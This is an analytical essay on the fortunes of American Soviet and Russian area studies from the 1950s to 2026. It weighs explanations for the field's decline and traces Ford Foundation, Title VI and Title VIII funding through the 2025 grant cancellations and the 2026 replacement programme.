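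Harvard's Russian Research Center had depended on the Ford Foundation since the 1950s. According to Kaplan's article *The Russian Collection*, in Harvard's student newspaper, Ford was still paying about 80 per cent of the centre's annual budget of roughly $150,000 in 1975 and planned to stop in July 1976. The foundations thought their job was to start new fields, and that a twenty-seven-year-old centre should support itself. That argument would have applied however dangerous the Soviet Union was. Ford offered a further $250,000 if Harvard and Columbia could raise $750,000 between them.

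The centre took on State Department contracts worth $90,000, but most of the money went on costs. Its director, Adam Ulam, was unenthusiastic about such work: "We don't want to study for the twentieth time the Soviet succession." The centre also asked companies that traded with the Soviet Union for support, but they had reason to be wary of funding scholars whom the Soviet press called falsifiers of history. Meanwhile, new PhDs in Russian history could not find acceptable teaching posts.

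Seven years later the centre was short of money again. The economist Abram Bergson warned that it could not continue beyond the following year without new funds, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Study Institute Fears Cuts* (1982). It supported fewer than ten master's students a year, down from about thirty in the 1950s. They shared a sum that its associate director, Marshall Goldman, considered enough for one student.

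The decline extended beyond Harvard. Robert Legvold, who directed Columbia's institute from 1986 to 1992, remembered the 1970s and much of the 1980s as a time when Soviet studies was short of money, students and research. He taught at Tufts for most of the 1970s and then worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, according to Columbia University's *Robert Legvold*, so he was describing more than one institute. The Harvard centre, now called the Davis Center, also records in its *History* that funding for area studies fell in the 1960s and 1970s.

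These accounts show that the field was in difficulty long before 1991, but they don't rule out declining fear as a cause. Goldman told The Harvard Crimson that support had fallen since the mid-1960s partly because Americans had become less afraid of the Soviets. He also blamed growing interest in other regions and the foundations' turn to domestic problems. If Goldman was right, the early decline had some of the same causes as the later one, because fear of an enemy can fade while the enemy still exists.

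### Area specialists against political scientists

Academics had their own reasons for turning away from area studies. In the 1960s and 1970s political scientists argued about whether the discipline or the area should come first, and one of them called the choice "rigor vs. mortis". Engerman explained at the Wilson Center that specialists on Soviet politics increasingly saw other political scientists as their colleagues, instead of the historians and literary scholars who studied the same country. Area studies of other regions faced hostility too. The *Editor's Foreword* to a 1998 issue of the *Latin American Research Review* says that Richard Lambert, who had surveyed area studies a quarter of a century earlier, was puzzled by "the force of negative feelings" towards it.

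Rational choice theory gave the critics of area studies a programme of their own. It assumes that voters, legislators and officials rank their goals, which are usually selfish, and act in the way they think will achieve them. Theorists build a mathematical model on these assumptions and test its predictions against data. *Irrational Exuberance* (Cohn, 1999) traces the movement to the department that William Riker built at the University of Rochester in the 1960s. Rochester required its graduate students to learn a second modern language, and Riker persuaded the university to count statistics towards the requirement. By the late 1990s, on one count, rational choice accounted for about 40 per cent of the articles in the discipline's leading journal.

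The argument came to a head in 1996. Robert Bates, a Harvard political scientist who had done much of his work on Africa, was president of the American Political Science Association's section on comparative politics, the study of how different countries are governed. In *Area Studies and the Discipline*, Bates (1996) told the section's members that scholars now agreed that area studies had "failed to generate scientific knowledge". He complained that area specialists resisted methods they did not fully understand and opposed hiring candidates who knew statistics and theory but were weak in languages. He saw the Social Science Research Council's decision to abolish its area committees as a symbol of the change. But he wanted area studies to survive because he thought political science needed its knowledge.

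A fuller exchange followed in June 1997 in *PS*, one of the association's journals. Bates (1997) argued in *Area Studies and the Discipline* that theory and local knowledge depend on each other. Suppose a faction leader withholds patronage from a follower. He may be starting a quarrel, or punishing an earlier betrayal as a step towards making peace. Game theory treats the two cases differently, but only somebody who knows the history can tell which it is.

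Chalmers Johnson, a specialist on Japan, replied with *Preconception vs. Observation* (1997), whose title casts rational choice as preconception and area studies as observation. Ian Lustick, who worked on Israel, proposed in *The Disciplines of Political Science* (1997) to study rational choice as a culture, much as an area specialist would study a foreign one. He had already objected to a proposal that scholars deposit their interview notes in public archives so that others could check their findings. He called this "monumentally wasteful", since a precise footnote already lets a reader check the evidence. John Harbeson, an Africa specialist, protested in the *Newsletter of the APSA Organized Section in Comparative Politics* (1997) that a theory of politics must be tested in every region, and that theory still rested too heavily on American and European experience.

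The dispute mattered because it affected who got jobs. Nancy Bermeo, a political scientist at Princeton, wrote in the same newsletter that the two camps often met only in "heated discussions over hiring and tenure positions". According to Bates, political scientists who studied foreign countries had long worked partly in area centres, which had their own money for seminars, fellowships and travel, so they had little reason to defer to the heads of their departments. As the centres' money shrank, department heads regained control and judged people by the standards of the discipline. Graduate students with limited time began to choose econometrics over African history.

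According to Bates, mid-career scholars were the most exposed. They had trained as area specialists but were now judged by standards that better suited younger colleagues. Departments that would once have promoted them often declined to, hoping to fill the posts later with younger scholars. Bates offers no figures for this, and he was a party to the dispute. But Stanley Hoffmann, a Harvard scholar of the older kind who combined history, theory and current affairs, told Cohn he doubted anyone of his generation would get tenure under the new conditions.

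Bates and Engerman disagree about the underlying cause. Engerman puts much of the blame on academics. Bates thought that powerful people outside the universities wanted to damage area studies because of government deficits and the end of the Cold War, and that quarrels on campus explained only why they were able to. The two explanations are compatible. Many political scientists had disliked area studies for decades, but outside money had protected the specialists. Once that money ran short, political scientists could act on their dislike when hiring.

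The exchange of 1997 is poor evidence for a decline before 1991, however, because it took place afterwards. Charles King noted in *Post-Postcommunism* (2000) that communism collapsed just as rational choice was becoming one of the main approaches in American political science. He wondered whether the debates would have gone differently if the Soviet system had fallen at another time. King thought that by 2000 the quarrel had largely died down, area specialists had become more rigorous, and theorists had become more interested in individual cases. But in *Comparative Politics Needs Area Studies, and Area Studies Needs Comparative Politics* (2025), the political scientist Tom Pepinsky remembers the heated debates lasting from roughly 1990 to 2010.

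### The failure to foresee the Soviet collapse

Critics also said that Sovietology had discredited itself. In the 1990s political scientists faulted area studies for, among other things, failing to predict the end of Soviet-style socialism. Engerman told ChinaTalk that this failure still weighs heavily on the field and caused controversy in Washington and among scholars for about five years after 1991.

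In the 1980s, experts typically listed a wide range of outcomes for the Soviet Union, from a return to Stalinism to the complete dissolution of the political order. They then settled on a narrow middle range, in which the country muddled through, well or badly. It had done so many times before, and Engerman notes that these conclusions were right until the collapse.

Chris Miller, a historian at Tufts University, defends the economists. Their projections from 1975 showed Soviet growth slowing over the following decade, and by then they no longer expected the Soviet economy to overtake the American one. The public did not hear this, and Miller recalls that Paul Samuelson's well-known economics textbook kept predicting that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States, but kept changing the date. The government had mostly asked economists practical questions, such as how much wartime aid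 the Soviet economy could absorb or how much Moscow could afford to spend on arms, which they could answer without predicting when the state would fall.

Engerman accepts only part of this defence. He says the economists got the general shape of the Soviet economy about right but somewhat overestimated production and living standards, which made it easier to misjudge the political stakes in the 1980s. Growth figures don't measure how little a government can provide before its people overthrow it, which was the crucial question.

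Historians were even less likely to be looking for signs of collapse, because few of them studied the period. Suny writes in *Sovietology and the End of the Cold War* that most historians left the years after 1953, more than half of Soviet history, to political scientists. King also defends the political scientists, who had no survey data and very little access to archives. He says that journalists and government analysts, not academics, guessed at Soviet politics from who stood next to whom on Lenin's mausoleum. He thinks the field's real weakness was a lack of evidence. He cites Peter Rutland, who counted eighty-seven American doctoral dissertations on Soviet politics from 1976 to 1987 and found that only seventeen were by people who had done research in the Soviet Union.

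The critics have a stronger case on the non-Russian nationalities, whose republics became independent states in 1991. King says the first major scholarly work on the politics of relations between Soviet ethnic groups appeared in 1986. Career incentives help explain the delay. Ronald Suny, a historian of the Caucasus who had to learn Armenian, Georgian and Turkish, recalled that it was "a professional disadvantage" not to centre one's research on Russia. Two universities, Washington and Berkeley, were more open to such work, but their programmes were small and outside the mainstream.

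The few specialists on the Soviet nationalities saw part of what was coming. Alexander Motyl told Columbia's interviewers about a series of conferences that began in 1988 or 1989 with "The Soviet Nationalities and Gorbachev". The next was "Soviet Nationalities against Gorbachev", and the last was "Soviet Nationalities without Gorbachev". But a field with more such specialists might still have missed the collapse. Engerman thinks the Soviet Union broke apart along national lines, but mainly because of economic pressure.

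There is little evidence that funders punished the field for failing to foresee the Soviet collapse. When Bates explained in 1996 why support for area studies was falling, he never mentioned that failure, though it would have helped his case. The Social Science Research Council abolished its committees for all regions, including those whose specialists had made no comparable mistake. *Area Studies in the Age of Globalization* describes the council and the foundations as responding quickly to the events of 1989, but responding to the end of the Cold War is different from judging the experts. The failure harmed the field's reputation and perhaps made its scholars easier to ignore, but it is much less clear that they lost grants because of it.

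### The revival of the 1980s

Engerman's account does not easily explain why money returned to the field in the 1980s, when political science was no friendlier to area specialists than before. In 1982 W. Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, made a large gift to Columbia, and the Rockefeller Foundation was planning to give two American centres $1 million each. Carnegie's return to the subject and Title VIII followed in 1983. Later in the decade, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Research Center Gets 1 Million*, the Mellon Foundation offered Harvard's centre $500,000 if it raised twice that sum within three years, and the Olin Foundation promised $100,000 a year.

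Renewed fear explains some of this. Relations between the superpowers had worsened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and Carnegie's new programme was about avoiding nuclear war. But the donors were also responding to the field's decline and the shortages of the 1970s. Harriman was worried that the field was growing weaker across the country, and Rockefeller wanted to strengthen the centres that remained.

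The Davis Center recalls that interest soared among students, academics and the public after 1985, when Gorbachev was making the Soviet Union less threatening. Carnegie Corporation's *Throwback Thursday* (2015) dates a surge in demand to the fall of the Berlin Wall and the Soviet collapse. Fear cannot easily explain this growth. The drama of events seems to have drawn people in, as it did students of Russian in the same years.

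The revival weakens the claim that the field was in steady decline from the 1960s. A narrower version of Engerman's argument survives, because the grants that could rescue an institute could not make a political science department hire a Russia specialist. Engerman himself thinks that Sovietologists had the ideas they needed to understand Gorbachev, but were too busy quarrelling to make use of the field's "most exciting moment". Legvold remembers shortages through much of the 1980s, which also suggests that the recovery came late and did not reach everyone.

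### What should have happened in other fields

If Engerman is right, money, student numbers and academic posts should have been falling before 1991, with no sudden break in that year. Evidence from Harvard and Columbia supports him on money and students in the 1970s, though the revival fits his view less well. The losses should also have been greater in disciplines that prize formal theory, such as political science and economics, than in history or literature, where scholars still need the language. Bates limited his argument to political science because he had found that other disciplines worked very differently.

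The agencies' narrower demands, the loss of trust and the rise of formal theory also affected other regional fields, so those fields should have declined in much the same way. This prediction holds up fairly well for academia. Lambert found hostility to area studies in general, and Harbeson was defending research on Africa. The journalist Jacob Heilbrunn, quoted in Owens (1996), *Area Studies*, wrote that by the late 1960s academic cooperation with the government was "in ill repute" across area studies. *How Academia Failed the Nation*, from the Middle East Forum, a frequent critic of academic Middle East studies, reports that half of the leading political science departments in the United States had no Middle East programme just before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The region had not lost its strategic importance, so the loss of an enemy cannot explain the gap.

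The prediction fits the evidence on funding less well. Harvard's Russian centre shared a building with institutes for Far Eastern and Middle Eastern studies, and in 1975 both were fashionable and well funded. "We don't have Japanese businessmen or sheiks to support us," Ulam told Kaplan. One building is a very small sample, but the contrast suggests that the shortages of the 1970s were partly peculiar to Soviet studies. Causes that affected all area studies cannot explain that difference. Goldman's suggestion that Americans had become less afraid of the Soviets might explain it, as might the lack of rich patrons with ties to the region.

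## The view that the field changed and did not collapse

Cooley and Gavrilis think "decline" is the wrong word for what happened to the field. Engerman and the people who blame the loss of the Soviet enemy disagree about when the decline began, but they agree that it happened. In Cooley and Gavrilis's account, the end of the Cold War brought "less a 'fall' and more a diffusion of research communities and institutional mission". Specialists who had studied Moscow's politics from a handful of institutes moved into other subjects, countries and professions. Cooley and Gavrilis wrote partly to answer Engerman's book and Charles King's 2015 article, and they conclude that area studies is "alive and well".

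### Where the specialists went

Cooley and Gavrilis think people remember the Cold War institutes too fondly, which makes the field's later decline look larger than it was. The early professors did have standing. Elizabeth Valkenier, who worked with Philip Mosely in the 1960s, remembered him turning down an invitation from President Johnson because it clashed with a seminar. But they had almost no rivals, since few other Americans had done research in the Soviet bloc or knew the officials. Cooley adds that those years were not so good for the women and émigrés at the institute.

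The Soviet collapse frightened many specialists, who wondered what they would study for the rest of their careers. Alexander Motyl, who worked on the Soviet nationalities, celebrated with champagne and a jig. He and some colleagues could now focus fully on Ukraine and other places the field had neglected. Other specialists worked outside the universities. Peter Charow became the founding director of the American Chamber of Commerce in Russia and later BP's vice president for the country, and helped negotiate some of the largest energy partnerships there. Rachel Denber went to Human Rights Watch and worked on the conflicts in Chechnya and Nagorno-Karabakh. In the mid-1990s she could use Russian archives freely and even interview officials of the FSB, the security service.

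These careers show that training in Soviet studies remained valuable after 1991. They are weaker evidence that the academic field stayed strong, because people who took jobs outside universities, such as a vice president of BP, were not supervising doctoral students.

Cooley and Gavrilis's best figure is that membership of the Association for the Study of Nationalities, a scholarly society for research on nationalism and ethnic conflict, doubled between 1994 and 1997. Émigré Ukrainian scholars had founded it in the early 1970s, and for a dozen years it attracted mostly Ukrainian and Baltic scholars, according to the association's own history. In the mid-1990s a large group of graduate students and new PhDs joined, attracted by the chance to do research in the region and by the ethnic conflicts there, and the society held its first world convention in 1996. But in *Association for the Study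 of Nationalities*, the American Historical Association gives a membership of only 1,000, so the doubling probably added hundreds of people, far fewer than the students whom Russian classes lost in the same decade.

### The same centres with new questions

In *Soviet and Post-Soviet Area Studies*, Bonnell and Breslauer (1998) looked at the whole country and made the more limited claim that the institutions had changed little since the collapse of communism, while the questions scholars asked and the disciplines they came from had changed a great deal. A later version of their essay, in *The Politics of Knowledge* (Szanton 2002), counts about fifteen major centres funded by the Department of Education, as before. Some had added "Eurasia" to their names, as Harvard's did in 2002.

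Before 1991, political scientists argued about whether the Soviet system was totalitarian or modernising, and whether it could reform itself. Afterwards they had to explain ethnic violence and institutions that had stopped working. They also asked how a government builds a new state after the old one collapses, and how it turns a planned economy into a market economy. In *Post-Sovietology, Area Studies, and the Social Sciences*, Walker told a seminar that the field had a future while the social sciences were turning to formal theory.

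Sociologists and anthropologists came back to the subject. They had led Harvard's refugee interviews in the 1950s but then turned elsewhere, because they could hardly do fieldwork in the Soviet Union. Between 1952 and 1972 the Ford Foundation gave 469 fellowships to graduate students of the region, of which six went to sociologists and two to anthropologists. After 1991 major departments in both disciplines tried to hire people who studied the former Soviet states. In 2002 the American Sociological Association elected as president Michael Burawoy, who studied the coal industry in Vorkuta, in the Russian Arctic, with Pavel Krotov.

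Economists moved the other way, out of universities. Their departments preferred econometrics and formal models to knowledge of a region, while the World Bank and similar bodies needed people who understood planned economies. Some of the best research on the economic transition therefore first appeared as working papers from these organisations. IREX, which ran research exchanges with the region, received only one application from an economist between 1996 and 1998. This move was diffusion in Cooley and Gavrilis's sense. It kept expertise in use, but it also took away the people who would have trained the next economists specialising in Russia. Bonnell and Breslauer expected that universities would not replace the older specialists when they retired.

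Their finding that institutions had changed little applies to the centres, which draw on professors whom the departments appoint. A university could keep its centre, with a new name and a federal grant, while the departments around it stopped hiring. They did find losses in the departments, where universities refilled fewer posts in the 1990s than in earlier decades. Few history departments still had three positions for medieval, imperial and Soviet Russia, and most could fill only one or two. Foundations were also sending more of their money to scholars and institutions inside the region.

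### Research that the Soviet Union had prevented

The case that the field changed and did not collapse is strongest for research. Historians of the Soviet Union had mostly studied the Civil War and the 1920s because Soviet authorities restricted the archives. The archives began to open under Gorbachev, and although they never opened completely, historians could soon work on almost the whole Soviet period. History departments, which had hardly recognised Soviet history as a specialism, slowly began to look for people who could teach it. Brown and Harvard universities brought former Soviet and American officials together to reconstruct events such as the Cuban missile crisis.

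Surveys changed even more. The American government had once spent about ten million dollars questioning some 3,000 Soviet emigrants because nobody could survey people still living in the Soviet Union. After 1991 the National Science Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation spent what Bonnell and Breslauer call "truly huge sums" on surveys of public and elite opinion in the former Soviet states.

Bryn Rosenfeld, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, used large surveys from Russia to test the old theory that a strong middle class promotes democracy. *Russian Studies Is Thriving, Not Dying* (Frye 2017) reports her finding that middle-class Russians were likely to protest against electoral fraud unless they worked for the state. For almost all of its history, the Soviet Union had no contested elections, no open surveys and hardly any private employers whose staff a researcher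 could compare with the state's. The finding matters outside Russia too, since many other governments employ a large part of their country's middle class.

Research on the other nationalities also gained from the open borders. *Central Asian Studies in 2025* (Khalid, 2025) dates the emergence of Central Asian studies to the years when scholars could first work in the region's archives and travel there easily. In the 1980s, most writing on Central Asia after the Russian conquest took its questions from Sovietology and relied on Russian sources. In 1999 Khalid began a book on the making of Uzbekistan, expecting to add to the new research on Soviet policy towards the nationalities. That research turned out to be of little use, because Moscow's decisions alone could not explain where the ideas of Muslim intellectuals in Turkestan came from. These intellectuals had begun to rethink their society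 before 1917, and they had been reading newspapers from the Ottoman Empire, Iran, Afghanistan and India.

Political scientists could also now compare fifteen states that had the same recent past but took very different paths, and ask which of their other differences mattered. In 2000, King found it hard to think of a single book on communism that had made a major impact outside the regional specialism, but he thought this was changing and gave Valerie Bunce's work as an example. Theorists of democratisation, who had worked mainly on southern Europe and Latin America, tended to think that a country's destination mattered more than its starting point. Bunce compared the communist states and found that starting points mattered a great deal, especially the institutions each regime had built. Some outcomes were surprising, and Yugoslavia had the bloodiest transition even though it had been the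 most liberal and open of Europe's socialist states.

King's later article on the decline of international studies does not contradict this. In 2000 he was judging the research, and he already noted that there was far less money for studying the politics of a single country than ten years earlier.

By 2017 Frye could point to four articles on Russia published in a year in the *American Political Science Review*, the discipline's leading journal, with two more on the way. The journal had averaged one or two a year since 1960. A few weeks later more than 3,000 specialists came to the field's annual convention, which PONARS Eurasia's *Russian Studies Is Thriving at ASEEES* cited as proof that he was right. Frye presented survey evidence there that Western sanctions had not made Russians rally round their government, though the sanctions had caused some anti-American feeling.

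### Whether losing money could help

According to Park's *Decline in US Expertise on Russia*, the political scientist Stephen Hanson told the Chronicle of Higher Education in 2014 that fading interest in the 1990s had forced him and his colleagues to be creative. "We became early specialists in globalization," he said, and he thought they had also found new ways to understand how the past shapes the present.

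Gilbert Doctorow, a research fellow at the American University in Moscow, went much further. In a 2013 opinion piece for The Moscow Times, *Defunding Russian Studies May Be a Blessing*, he welcomed the end of Title VIII funding and suggested that it might be no bad thing to "lose a generation of Russian experts" and start again. He thought Soviet studies had died in the mid-1980s, before the Soviet Union collapsed. Its scholars believed they already understood the Soviet system and that it could not change, so they had no open questions to attract good students. He thought the field revived in the 1990s but soon went stale again, with scholars caring only about human rights and democracy campaigners and ignoring the rest of a vast country.

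Doctorow was right that a field can settle on a mistaken picture. In *Eyes Wide Shut*, Goode (2016) examined 521 articles on politics in seven post-Soviet countries, published between 1999 and 2008. He found that many scholars kept treating the region as democratising after its governments had become more authoritarian, partly because they reused data from the 1990s. Scholars who had done fieldwork were more likely to notice the change. Title VIII grants paid for some fieldwork, so ending them would make the fault Doctorow complained of harder to correct.

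The cut also hurt newcomers, who needed the grants, rather than Doctorow's targets. Those were established figures such as Michael McFaul, then ambassador in Moscow, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, who no longer needed them. Hanson made his first trip to Leningrad on a FLAS fellowship and finished his first book with a Title VIII grant as a junior professor. Public money had trained the people who became creative when interest faded. Hanson told the Chronicle that a deep understanding of the region "takes 20 years", so a fresh start would be slow.

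Doctorow compared what was coming to the 1920s, when the United States had no serious school of Russian studies and the young diplomat George Kennan had to go to Germany for his training. The comparison weakens his argument, because it shows that a country that gives up its own experts has to rely on another country's to train new ones.

Smyth (2023) argues in *Plus ça change* that the field changed its methods dramatically in the 1990s without starting over. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 exposed new gaps in research and some inaccurate assumptions, and she thinks the field can recognise its dead ends and adjust again. She wants scholars to add new approaches to the old ones instead of replacing them, which requires that enough people who know the old approaches still work in the field.

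### Good research and missing successors

Most of the testimony for this view comes from people whose careers survived the 1990s. Cooley commissioned the interviews as director of the Harriman Institute, which was approaching its seventieth anniversary. He and Gavrilis looked for variety and included people of the left and the right, academics and policy specialists, and some with more sympathy for Russia than others. But all twenty-six were directors, professors, staff, alumni or senior affiliates of one institute. The interviews were unlikely to include students who gave up Russian in 1993, or new PhDs who never found a post and left the field.

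Frye is also an insider who holds a chair at Columbia and edits one of the field's journals. He is careful, though, to limit his claim to political science. The six articles he lists, which had eleven authors in total, are good evidence that the best work on Russia had become very good, but they don't show how many people were learning to do it.

Research can stay good for decades after training has shrunk, because a professor hired in 1990 may still be publishing thirty years later. Hanson similarly thought that, in his own generation, the field had come through the years of low interest better than expected because twenty years of steady support had produced a body of experts, though a smaller one. On his account, funding from before 1991 helped produce some of the research that Frye and King admired.

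Goode's figures on fieldwork support the same conclusion. Only 44 per cent of the articles on Russia reported any. In an earlier study of the same decade, he had found that those still doing fieldwork there were mostly established scholars who had started in the 1990s or early 2000s. Newcomers tended to apply their methods in countries where research was easier. Goode thinks Russia's growing authoritarianism put them off, so the pattern is not evidence that American money had run out. It does suggest that Russia's opening in the 1990s benefited one generation of scholars more than the next.

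Frye has a partial answer, because scholars who trained after the Soviet collapse wrote much of the work he praises. Some came from Russia. Four of the nine graduate students working on Russia whom he had advised in the previous decade were Russian citizens. They already knew the language, so American political science could produce good research on Russia even while fewer Americans studied Russian, as long as foreign students were able to come. However, Frye was describing the strongest programmes, and ASEEES had reported two years earlier that the social sciences as a whole were losing graduate students and faculty who worked on Russia.

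Research did spread to other countries, but less than the word "diffusion" suggests. Of the 521 articles Goode counted, 345 were about Russia, 65 about Ukraine and only 5 about Armenia.

Since 2022 the field has lost much of the access that its gains depended on. ASEEES's *The State of Russian Studies in the United States* concluded that the invasion of Ukraine and the crackdown that followed made it impossible to collect reliable data inside Russia. Kramer (2025) notes in *The Soviet system, the Soviet state, and Western expertise on the USSR* that many leading Russian historians of the Soviet period have gone into long-term exile. Historians have adapted again, and Khalid reports that many who can no longer use Russian archives are looking for material elsewhere. The archives of Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are generally open and full of documents in Russian.

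Khalid nevertheless doubts that Central Asian studies is a field. It has two significant journals and, since 2000, a scholarly society with annual conferences and prizes. But the North American faculty posts devoted to Central Asia "can be counted on the fingers of one hand". Everyone else who studies the region holds a post with a broader title and spends much of their time teaching about other places.

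## Whether the money followed the danger, 1958 to 2026

American students abandoned Russian within a few years of the Soviet collapse, but the federal government kept funding the field for much longer. Laura Adams, who had relied on federal grants since her language classes in the 1990s, took the money for granted until Washington began cutting it in 2011, twenty years after the collapse. The three accounts of the field differ mainly over when it declined and which parts declined, so dated figures can help to choose between them. This section follows federal grants, foundation money and student numbers separately because they did not move together.

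### Title VIII in constant dollars

Title VIII pays only for work on the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, so its budget is the most direct measure of what Washington would spend on studying this region alone. Congress set aside $5 million for the program for 1985, and its budget averaged about $4.5 million a year in the 2000s. It received $3.3 million for 2012, nothing for 2013, and $1.5 million for 2014.

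Inflation makes these sums hard to compare. The consumer price index averaged 107.6 in 1985, 179.9 in 2002 and 229.6 in 2012. In 2012 prices, the $5 million from 1985 was worth about $10.7 million, and the $4.5 million from 2002 was worth about $5.7 million. Adams, who used early 2013 prices, put the 2002 sum at nearly $5.8 million.

| Fiscal year | Title VIII budget | In 2012 dollars |
|---|---|---|
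| 1985 | $5.0 million | $10.7 million |
| 2002 | $4.5 million | $5.7 million |
| 2012 | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| 2013 | nothing | nothing |
| 2014 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |

Between 1985 and 2002 the budget fell by a tenth in cash terms but lost 46 per cent of its buying power. Inflation can cause such a loss without anybody deciding that Russia matters less, and it was already reducing the budget's value before the Soviet Union dissolved. A budget frozen at $5 million from 1985 would have lost a fifth of its value by 1991. From 2002 to 2012, inflation and cuts reduced its buying power by another 43 per cent.

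Adams's figures start in 2002 and leave out the 1990s, when the loss of an enemy should have done the most damage. A lasting collapse in that decade seems unlikely, given that the programme had a budget of $4.5 million in 2002, but it could have grown or shrunk for a few years before then.

In the years before the cuts, the programme also increasingly favoured research on countries other than Russia and on places outside Russia's largest cities. Cooley and Gavrilis's idea that the field spread out fits this shift better than the idea that the sponsor was preoccupied with its old rival.

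### The cuts of 2011 to 2013

The bill that averted a US government shutdown in April 2011 required $40 billion of cuts, about 4 per cent of the previous year's spending. Programmes for the study of foreign countries lost a much larger share. By Adams's account, Title VI funding fell by about 40 per cent, from roughly $110 million in 2010 to $68 million, and Title VIII funding by 30 per cent. The State Department's educational and cultural exchanges lost only 5.5 per cent.

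Title VIII lost less than Title VI, which covers the whole world. If Washington had been dropping Russia because the Cold War was over, Title VIII should have lost more. The White House had proposed the cuts to the Department of Education's international programmes, although it said it supported international education. It gave priority to Pell Grants, which help students pay for college. Adams concluded that a programme has no defence against a hasty decision unless it has a champion in Congress or in its own department.

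Title VIII had just lost Huber and Obey, and the law now only permitted the State Department to fund it. Christopher Dodd, who had supported Title VI in the Senate, had retired too. Title VIII's allocation for 2012 dropped to $1 million before recovering to $3.3 million. Adams received advice that scholars should not demand meetings with members of Congress about the program, because attention was unlikely to help.

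The next year, Title VIII received no appropriation for the fiscal year that ended in September 2013, as Inside Higher Ed reported. Scholars typically spend the money a year after the government allocates it, so the cut affected fellowships for 2013-14. Yalowitz and Rojansky wrote in The National Interest that the State Department had decided to use the funds for something else. Of all the federal cuts, this one best supports the view that the field suffered from the loss of its enemy, because it targeted a programme devoted to one region.

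The programme returned after the annexation of Crimea with $1.5 million, about a seventh of what Congress had set aside for 1985, after adjusting for inflation. Park, the director of ASEEES, valued it partly because scholars could keep lobbying for a programme that still existed. The crisis in Ukraine may have brought the money back, but only a small part of it. The series ends too early to show whether the full-scale invasion of 2022 brought more.

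### Russia and the other regions

Title VI funding continued for more than thirty years after the Soviet Union collapsed. But from 2006 to 2010, by Adams's figures, centres for Russia, Eastern Europe and Eurasia received less of it than those for the Middle East, Latin America or East Asia.

The ranking of the other regions does not follow danger either. Latin America, which few Americans regarded as a threat, ranked first until East Asia overtook it. The Middle East never ranked first, although American troops were fighting in Iraq throughout. Because the comparison begins in 2006, it cannot show whether Russia ranked higher during the Cold War.

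The number of centres for Russia and its neighbours changed little, from about fifteen in the 1990s to thirteen in 2025.

These centres had kept less than 60 per cent of their 2007 funding by the time Adams wrote. The extra loss she found for Russia probably came mostly from cuts to centres for every region. In 2011 the Department of Education cut National Resource Center grants for every region by 47 per cent but left FLAS fellowships almost untouched, at more than $35 million. The total for international education includes those fellowships, so it would have fallen less than the money for centres even if every region had fared alike.

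The department's choice to protect fellowships suggests that officials still wanted to train students. Adams wrote that nobody in or out of government seemed to oppose paying students to learn languages that mattered for national security. Governments, foundations and universities were much less willing to pay a proper salary to the people who taught those languages and ran the fellowships. After 2011, the security argument still helped justify funding for students, but it did not protect the institutions that trained them.

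### The cancellation of 2025

In the spring of 2025, President Trump's administration disbanded the Department of Education office that ran Title VI, where seven people administered the programme directly. In September the department sent the same notice to all 228 grant holders in the seven Title VI programmes, ending their grants. The fullest account is *Title VI Today and the Future(s) of SEEES* (Magdó, 2026). Magdó has an interest in the programme, as associate director of Pittsburgh's centre for the region and a board member of the council that represents National Resource Centers.

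In the notice, the U.S. Department of Education said the programmes "are inconsistent with Administration priorities and do not advance American interests or values". It added that its 2026 budget request included no money for them. According to Magdó, the department gave no evidence that any grant holder had performed badly. It moved the $86 million to historically Black colleges and universities as a one-time extra payment, according to *Funding for International Education Terminated* by NAICU, an association of private colleges.

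The department could do this because Congress had kept Title VI at its existing level for 2025 through a law that extended the previous budget without specifying how the department had to spend the money. The word "may" had left the State Department similar freedom over Title VIII. In both cases scholars had persuaded Congress to allow the spending but not to require it, and officials used the money for other things.

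Grant holders could ask the department to reconsider. The council of centres surveyed 124 centres and fellowship programmes. About 90 per cent replied, and 80 confirmed that they had appealed. The department rejected the appeals in identical terms and restored none of the grants.

Thirteen centres for Russia, Eastern Europe and Eurasia lost just over $3.3 million. Fourteen fellowship programmes for the region lost around $4 million a year, enough for about 220 students. Together these sums are about an eighth of the $60 million the government had been spending on centres and fellowships for all regions. The centres' grants averaged about $250,000. Before the cuts of 2011, a centre for the region typically received $250,000 to $350,000, so the average grant had not grown in fifteen years, even without adjusting for inflation.

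The department cancelled these grants in the fourth year of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, with the same letter it sent to centres for African and Latin American studies. It had no particular objection to the study of Russia, but it made no exception for the field because of the war.

### The replacement programme of 2026

Congress restored the money in January 2026 with votes from both parties. It gave $80.6 million to the department's international education programmes, which include Title VI and the Fulbright-Hays grants for study and research abroad. *Language Education Wins in FY26 Minibus, WLARA Funding Increase* reports that this was $5 million less than the previous year. This time Congress also tried to limit the department's freedom by requiring adequate staffing and a report every two weeks on how it was managing the grants. But the department could still choose which Title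 VI programmes to run, as long as it committed the money by 30 September.

In June the Departments of Education and State replaced the usual Title VI competition with a single new programme, Centers Aligned with Areas of National Need. NAICU's *ED and State Departments to Award $80 Million in International Education Grants* reports that the programme had $70 million and that each grant would be worth $1.2 million to $1.4 million over four years. *How Trump's Pocket Rescissions Could Affect Higher Ed* (Blake, 2026) reports that universities had 25 days to apply and that the Education Department expected to make about 50 awards. The department had cancelled 228 awards the year before.

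For the new programme, the U.S. Department of Education gave Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Hungarian, Polish, Russian and Czech as examples of the languages it wanted universities to teach, and Latin America, Europe and Russia as examples of regions. Other languages were eligible, but the examples included neither Chinese nor Arabic. Officials do not seem to have chosen the examples by how much danger each country posed to the United States.

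In July the department proposed repealing the regulations that govern Title VI, and the American Historical Association objected that it had not justified the change. On 25 September, the White House asked Congress to cancel $810 million of spending across several agencies, including about $70 million for international education. A president may withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request. The fiscal year had less than a week left, so the money would lapse before Congress had to answer (Knott, 2026, *White House Tries to Cancel Millions for International Ed Programs*). Congress's audit office, the GAO, considers this tactic illegal and repeated that opinion on 29 September (Spitalniak, 2026, *Trump targets $70M for international scholars in $810M funding clawback*). Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's appropriations committee, also called it a clear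 violation of the law.

The White House described the spending as "woke international education" and complained about grants that brought foreign students and faculty to the United States and about dissertations on queer and trans communities abroad. These reasons had nothing to do with Russia. Defenders argued that the programmes served national security. Fanta Aw, who heads NAFSA, an association of international educators, told Blake that the programmes had trained speakers of Urdu and Farsi for the government after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had since helped it respond to the war in Ukraine.

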